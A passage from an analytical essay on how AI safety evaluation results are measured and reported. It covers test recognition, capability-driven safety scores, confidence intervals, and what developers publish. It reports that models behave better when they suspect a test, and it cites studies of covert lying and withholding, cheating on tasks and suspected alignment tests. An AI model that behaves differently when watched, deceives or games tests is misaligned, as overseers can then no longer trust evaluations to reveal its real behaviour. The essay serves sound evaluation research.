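Suppose both models in the invented example respond harmfully to 14% of prompts when they take the conversation for real and 4% when they recognise a test. If the old model recognises 20% of the tests and the new model recognises 50%, their measured rates are 12% and 9%. The difference in recognition accounts for the developer's entire improvement, although users who sent the same prompts would get harmful responses 14% of the time from either model. The test understates the old model's rate by 2 percentage points and the new model's by 5, so the bias does not cancel when the two are compared.

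Recognition would make the new model look worse if h_R were higher than h_U. OpenAI's study of warnings, mentioned in the first section, is an example. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, in work by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, six models did 10 to 37 points worse on the test than in comparable real cases. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

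The models' guesses about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They respected the warning in 61% of attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 23% of those where they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test and real cases only approximately, so other differences between the cases could account for some of the gap.

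Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of cause. Anthropic ran one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had called out or refused tests about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals for fake or suspicious content, it mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that awareness explained only part of the improvement.

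OpenAI and Apollo Research found a similar effect after training o3 not to deceive. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that covert rule-breaking, such as lying or withholding information, fell from 13.0% to 0.4% of test cases. The training also made the model mention tests more explicitly in its reasoning. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed those remarks and decreased when they added them. The fall to 0.4% therefore overstates how much the training would help when the model does not suspect a test.

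Estimates of how often models recognise tests depend on the method used. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found internal signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Clear signs appeared in 7.6% of individual conversation turns, and in most of these (6.5% of all turns) the model did not voice its suspicion. Counting only what the model said would have missed six out of seven clear cases. The figures given earlier for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 are not comparable, because they count only cases where awareness affected a choice.

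A model's awareness that it is being tested can also rise while its scores stay level. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statements that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. If that awareness improves behaviour on those tests, equal scores could hide a decline in behaviour outside them.

In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that it may be underestimating how consistently models recognise tests. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company considers its tools for measuring this imperfect. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by basing them on real internal transcripts. It also plans to keep using evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after release.

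Evaluators can check for the effect of test awareness by suppressing it in both models and comparing them again, though this requires access to the models' internals and may alter other behaviour. This is better than discarding the transcripts in which a model voices suspicion, which does not fix the problem because much of the suspicion is unspoken. The two models may also recognise different scenarios as tests, so the remaining transcripts would not be a fair comparison.

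More realistic tests are much harder for a model to distinguish from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests. It labelled only 5.1% of simulated deployments as tests, close to the 5.4% of real conversations that it mislabelled. GPT-5.2 brought up being evaluated far less often when it wasn't asked, doing so in 27% of tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) and 0.018% of real conversations.

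AI agents are harder to test realistically because they rely on working tools. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, an AI model asked which of two transcripts was real chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and read-only network services, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. But OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that inconsistent tool responses can expose even a simulation built from real conversations, and that newer models detect such flaws more easily. A test that was realistic enough for an older model may therefore need to be improved before it is used on a newer one.

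Even if neither model recognises the test, the same scenario may make one model fail more readily than the other. Anthropic cautions that models' failure rates in its audits may differ partly because it has not found the version of a scenario most likely to make a given model fail.

### Safety scores that rise with general capability

A safety score can also improve just because the model has become more capable overall. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave dozens of models a single capability score each, based on ordinary capability tests, and correlated these with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, including those for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and for a benchmark of ethical judgement. But on a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models had worse safety scores. Ren and colleagues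 warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

If a model gives fewer false answers about medicines because it is more capable, patients still benefit. But a developer who credits its safety training with the improvement has to subtract the part that capability would predict. Suppose that, among earlier models, the harmful rate fell by 0.2 points for each point on a capability index, and the new model scores ten points higher. Capability then predicts two points of the three-point drop. The remaining point has a margin of error of at least 2.6 points, so it is not evidence that the training worked.

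A more capable model can also do more damage with each failure. If the new model gives a quarter fewer harmful answers but each one is a third more useful to an attacker, the total harm stays the same.

Later data do not support the idea that safety scores in general just follow capability. In its factor analysis, the UK AI Security Institute found that refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, so the two cannot both track capability closely. Williams and colleagues observed rates of forbidden content in real use, and six of the nine rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for the older, less capable GPT-5. Hateful content rose from 11 to 39 per 100,000 replies, while help with non-violent wrongdoing fell from 31 to 11. Users' requests also changed over the same period, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the models.

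Other results suggest that some broad quality does lie behind many safety scores. Sheahan and Carroll had an AI judge look for any misconduct in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and ranked models by how often the judge found it. For 11 models, they compared this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97, even though the WildChat prompts came from everyday chats and the Petri scenarios were designed to provoke deception and resistance to oversight.

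Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not choose between them. Everyday chats may carry information about how models behave when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. In that case, a model could rise in the ranking without becoming less likely to deceive the people who oversee it.

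## What reports should state, and what they state now

Readers can check a claimed improvement only with the numbers that the developer chooses to publish. To calculate the paired interval in the example, they need to know how often the judge flagged both models on the same prompt. The developer has this count and could report it in one line. Governments, AI companies and researchers have started to publish guidance on what an evaluation report should contain, but little of it is binding and some of it omits statistics.

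### Rules and advice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, evaluations should be valid and reproducible. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

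The other documents are voluntary. STREAM, a 2025 standard for published reports on chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to state their sample sizes and uncertainty, and whether they checked automated graders against people. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft guide that covers only automated benchmarks, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft calls for evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment, on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not.

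Such guides may not cover a test like the one in the example. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for an international network of government institutes, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, including automated refusal tests. It also does not cover how to interpret results.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* fits the example more closely. According to Ryan, it gives developers three priorities: defining what to measure before testing, validating AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell improvements from noise. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* adds that Anthropic separates tests of how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular intervention changed its behaviour. A developer who credits new safety training with the three-point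 fall needs the second kind of test. Comparing two finished models can't show that the training caused the fall if the models also differ in other ways.

Three more documents come from industry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers tests run by outside organisations. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* contains shared advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* is for researchers seeking grants to study how AI affects users. The table shows what each document asks for.

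| Subject | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic (wellbeing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | no request for an interval | nothing | repeated runs, averaged; a large enough sample |
| Comparing models | same tasks, scoring and budget; a fixed harness or set of harnesses | several kinds of prompt for each task | no small changes to prompts or format |
| Judge's errors | checks for faulty scoring, but no accuracy figures | nothing | agreement between grader and experts |
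| Gap between test and claim | how closely the test matches the claim | tests of the whole system as well as the model | how simulated users may differ from real ones |

None of the three asks for conversion error, so a developer could follow them all and still publish a forecast of harm per million conversations without saying how far its earlier forecasts missed. OpenAI comes closest, because it asks for evidence of how well a result generalises to the broader claim. But its post sets aside how outsiders should test a model's propensities, and Anthropic uses "safety evaluation" to mean that kind of test.

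OpenAI argues that comparing two models requires a standard harness, while estimating what one model can do at its best requires the strongest harness a capable user would choose. In a UK AISI test of hacking skills, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. If a developer gave the new model a larger budget than the old one, the measured change would partly reflect the budget. OpenAI also wants reports to state how confirmed cheating affected the score. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

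An evaluator can use several wordings of each scenario, as the Frontier Model Forum wants, and still follow Anthropic's warning against small changes to prompts by giving both models exactly the same wordings. The wordings of one scenario then form a cluster, which the interval has to account for.

Reports should give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model. Anthropic's wellbeing criteria include the rate of agreement between judge and experts, but a high agreement rate can hide the error that matters most in a comparison. In the earlier case, where a gap in specificity accounted for nearly all of the improvement, the judge would agree with perfect experts on about 96% of the old model's responses and 99% of the new model's.

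The same criteria suggest at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests and 100 for complex conversations. If the two models' labels disagree as often as in the example, a test with 1,000 unrelated prompts would detect a change of about 2.6 points 80% of the time. With 100 conversations, the change would have to be about 8.4 points to be detected as often. A hundred conversations are therefore enough to find a serious problem, but too few to compare two successive models that both behave well.

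Anthropic fails a model if it responds inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation, according to Business Standard, so longer conversations give it more chances to fail. If the chance of a failure is 1% per reply and replies are independent, a model fails about 5% of five-reply conversations and 18% of twenty-reply ones. Two models' failure rates are comparable only if their conversations are about equally long. The simulated user also reacts to each model's replies, so the two models receive different messages after the opening, and evaluators can pair the results only by scenario.

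### Standard errors or 95% intervals

Error bars that extend one standard error either side of a score cover the true value about 68% of the time. Bars showing a 95% confidence interval are about twice as long. Arawjo argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies should draw 95% intervals, because readers treat a gap between any two error bars as near-certain proof of a difference.

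The invented example shows how much this choice can affect what readers see. With standard errors, the old model's bar runs from 10.5% to 13.5% and the new one's from 7.7% to 10.3%, so the bars do not overlap. With 95% intervals, they overlap by more than two points. The data are the same either way, and the unpaired comparison gives a p-value of 0.12.

When the error bars of two independent estimates are equally long and just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 if the bars show standard errors and 0.006 if they show 95% intervals. Readers who treat touching bars as the boundary of significance will therefore see too many differences with standard-error bars and too few with 95% intervals. For a difference to be significant at the 5% level, standard-error bars must be separated by about three quarters of a standard error, while 95% bars can overlap by almost 30% of their full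 length.

Standard errors are still worth printing in a table because a reader can combine them into an interval for the difference at any confidence level. Arawjo agrees that developers should report them.

Error bars of any length can also mislead readers. Arawjo cites 2014 experiments by Correll and Gleicher, which found that readers treat every value inside the bar as plausible and every value outside it as ruled out. Charts that fade out gradually led to more accurate judgements. For AI tests, Arawjo suggests a version that is solid across the 95% interval, then fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at 99.9%.

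This is a sensible way to show one model's score, but it plots the two models separately, so it can't show the paired result. A developer who claims a change should plot the change itself, which in the example would be a single bar from −5.6 to −0.4 points next to a line at zero. The bar should be labeled as a 95% interval, with the sources of error it covers.

### What developers publish

Arawjo found that error bars in recent charts from AI companies almost always showed standard errors, and many had no clear label. Scale AI labelled the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range". METR's chart of time horizons was the only report he had found with 95% intervals. Anthropic labelled some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which leaves unclear whether they show a standard error or an interval. If Anthropic resampled only the attempts at each problem, the bars also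 leave out the uncertainty from which problems happened to be in the test. Academic work is not much better, as Arawjo notes that only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers mentioned in the first section used any statistical test.

Many safety claims consist of percentages for two models. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic compares how even-handedly Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 treat different viewpoints. It gives results for the API, which developers use to build products, and for the claude.ai chatbot. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone which changes are larger than chance would produce, but they can work out how many prompts the test would need to distinguish each change from chance. The last column below gives that number, assuming that each score is a share of unrelated prompts and that the two models' results are independent.

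| Measure and setting | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Prompts per model for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness, API | 86.2% | 97.9% | about 40 |
| Even-handedness, claude.ai | 95.7% | 99.0% | about 180 |
| Acknowledging other views, API | 45.7% | 41.4% | about 1,020 |
| Acknowledging other views, claude.ai | 52.9% | 60.2% | about 350 |

The gain in even-handedness through the API would be convincing in almost any serious test. Confirming the fall in acknowledging other views would take about a thousand prompts, or perhaps half that with pairing. The second measure also depends on test conditions, since it fell through the API but rose on claude.ai, where Claude has standing instructions to engage even-handedly.

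A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". That could mean a fall from 50 wrongly blocked requests to 20, or from 5,000 to 2,000. Anthropic also explains that part of the reduction came from now allowing people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities. That part reflects a change of policy and would have happened even if the safeguards were no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

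Some reports assert that a change is real without showing why. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model scored lower than its predecessor on two versions of a test that gives it a harmful side task. Anthropic was confident that the lower score was real, but thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, points out that the card does not explain this confidence. A repeat test or an interval for the difference would have explained it. Readers have particular reason to ask for an explanation when a lower score is good news, as it is on a test of dangerous capabilities.

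Some reports are better. The sandbox results for Mythos 5.2 included the number of scenarios, so readers could tell which gaps were larger than chance would explain. OpenAI praises Apollo Research for publishing a reassuring result on GPT-5.5 together with a reason to doubt it. GPT-5.5 did not underperform when told that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. But in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test.

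### A model report for the example

The table below reports the invented comparison in full. In this version, both models were tested on 500 unrelated prompts in one session on the same server. The developer also has 300 expert-labelled responses from each model and has checked the conversion to the expensive test on models that were not used to fit it.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Main metric | flagged share, chosen before the test |
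| Raw counts | old 60 of 500, new 45 of 500; both flagged 30, only old 30, only new 15, neither 425 |
| Paired difference | −3.0 points (95% interval −5.6 to −0.4) |
| Judge's errors, each model | sensitivity 0.90 (0.83 to 0.94), specificity 0.97 (0.94 to 0.99) |
| Difference after correcting the judge | −3.4 points (−8.1 to +1.3) |
| Repeat test, old model | 36 labels changed; standard deviation 1.2 points |
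| Conversion to the expensive test | −2.4 points (−8.4 to +3.6); typical error on left-out models 2 points |
| Smallest detectable change | 3.7 points |
| Supported claim | The judge flags the new model less often on prompts like these. |

The data support a narrower claim than the one the developer announced. They do not establish that harmful responses became rarer, because the corrected interval includes zero, or that results improved on the expensive test. The measured decrease is also smaller than the smallest detectable change, so it may well overstate the true decrease. Under the clustered version of the test, the data would not support even the narrower claim.

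### Cost, false precision and selective reporting

Filling in most rows of the table costs nothing, because anyone who has run the test already has the counts. The repeat test takes another 500 responses. Expert labels are the main expense, and a developer who cannot afford 300 per model can use the cheaper check of flagged responses described earlier. Expense is a stronger objection for tests of AI agents, where a single attempt can be long and costly. A developer who can afford only a few attempts should still publish the smallest detectable change and make weaker claims.

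A more serious worry is that a precise-looking interval makes a bad test seem trustworthy. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, says the card's "reassurance outruns the evidence". It questions whether the behavioural metrics measure alignment at all, citing the model's awareness of tests and the use of very similar AI models as judges. No interval would fix these problems. The best a report can do is give a separate interval for each stage, so that readers see the margin grow from 2.6 points for the judge's labels to 4.7 for harmful responses and 6.0 for the expensive test. It should also describe any unmeasured errors in the text next to the claim.

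Intervals also do little against selective reporting. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* cites the Claude 4 system card as saying that Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to guide the training. nostalgebraist suspects that the company stopped once the model passed enough of them. Any model released this way would pass most of the tests, whether or not it is safe in the sense they were meant to measure.

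Choosing the snapshot with the best score also makes the result look better by chance, as choosing among private versions of Llama 4 did. With the response noise that the repeat test found in the example, the lowest score among ten equally safe snapshots would be about 1.3 points too low on average, almost half of the announced fall. Testing the chosen snapshot again removes this error. Removing the effect of training the model until it does well on these particular prompts requires new prompts that nobody used during development.

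A plan written in advance limits the other choices. It should name the main metric, the prompts, the judge, the method for calculating the interval, the correction for multiple comparisons and the margin for any claim that nothing changed. OpenAI's study of simulated deployments included a planned test of this kind, and reported the result even though it did not favour OpenAI's own method. Developers can still run unplanned analyses if they label them as unplanned. A plan only helps if readers can confirm that it was written before the developer saw the results, so the developer should publish it or give it to an outside evaluator beforehand.

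Releasing the result for every prompt would help readers more than any summary table. They could calculate the paired difference, group the prompts by scenario and try other corrections. They could also find mistakes. Anthropic has corrected figures in the Claude 4 system card for a test of impossible coding tasks.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some prompts and withholding the rest. It has good reasons, since dangerous prompts can help attackers and published ones can end up in the training data of later models. But the analyses described here don't need the prompts' text. A file with 500 rows, each giving a scenario number, the judge's label for each model and the expert's label where one exists, would be enough to recalculate most of the model report.

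Outside reviewers can examine what has to stay secret. METR did this in 2025 for Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions in the public version justified on balance. Reviewers can also question a developer's methodology while accepting its conclusion. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has since done this for an Anthropic risk report, affirming that the risk is low. Such reviews remain optional, and thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that under its current safety policy, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports.
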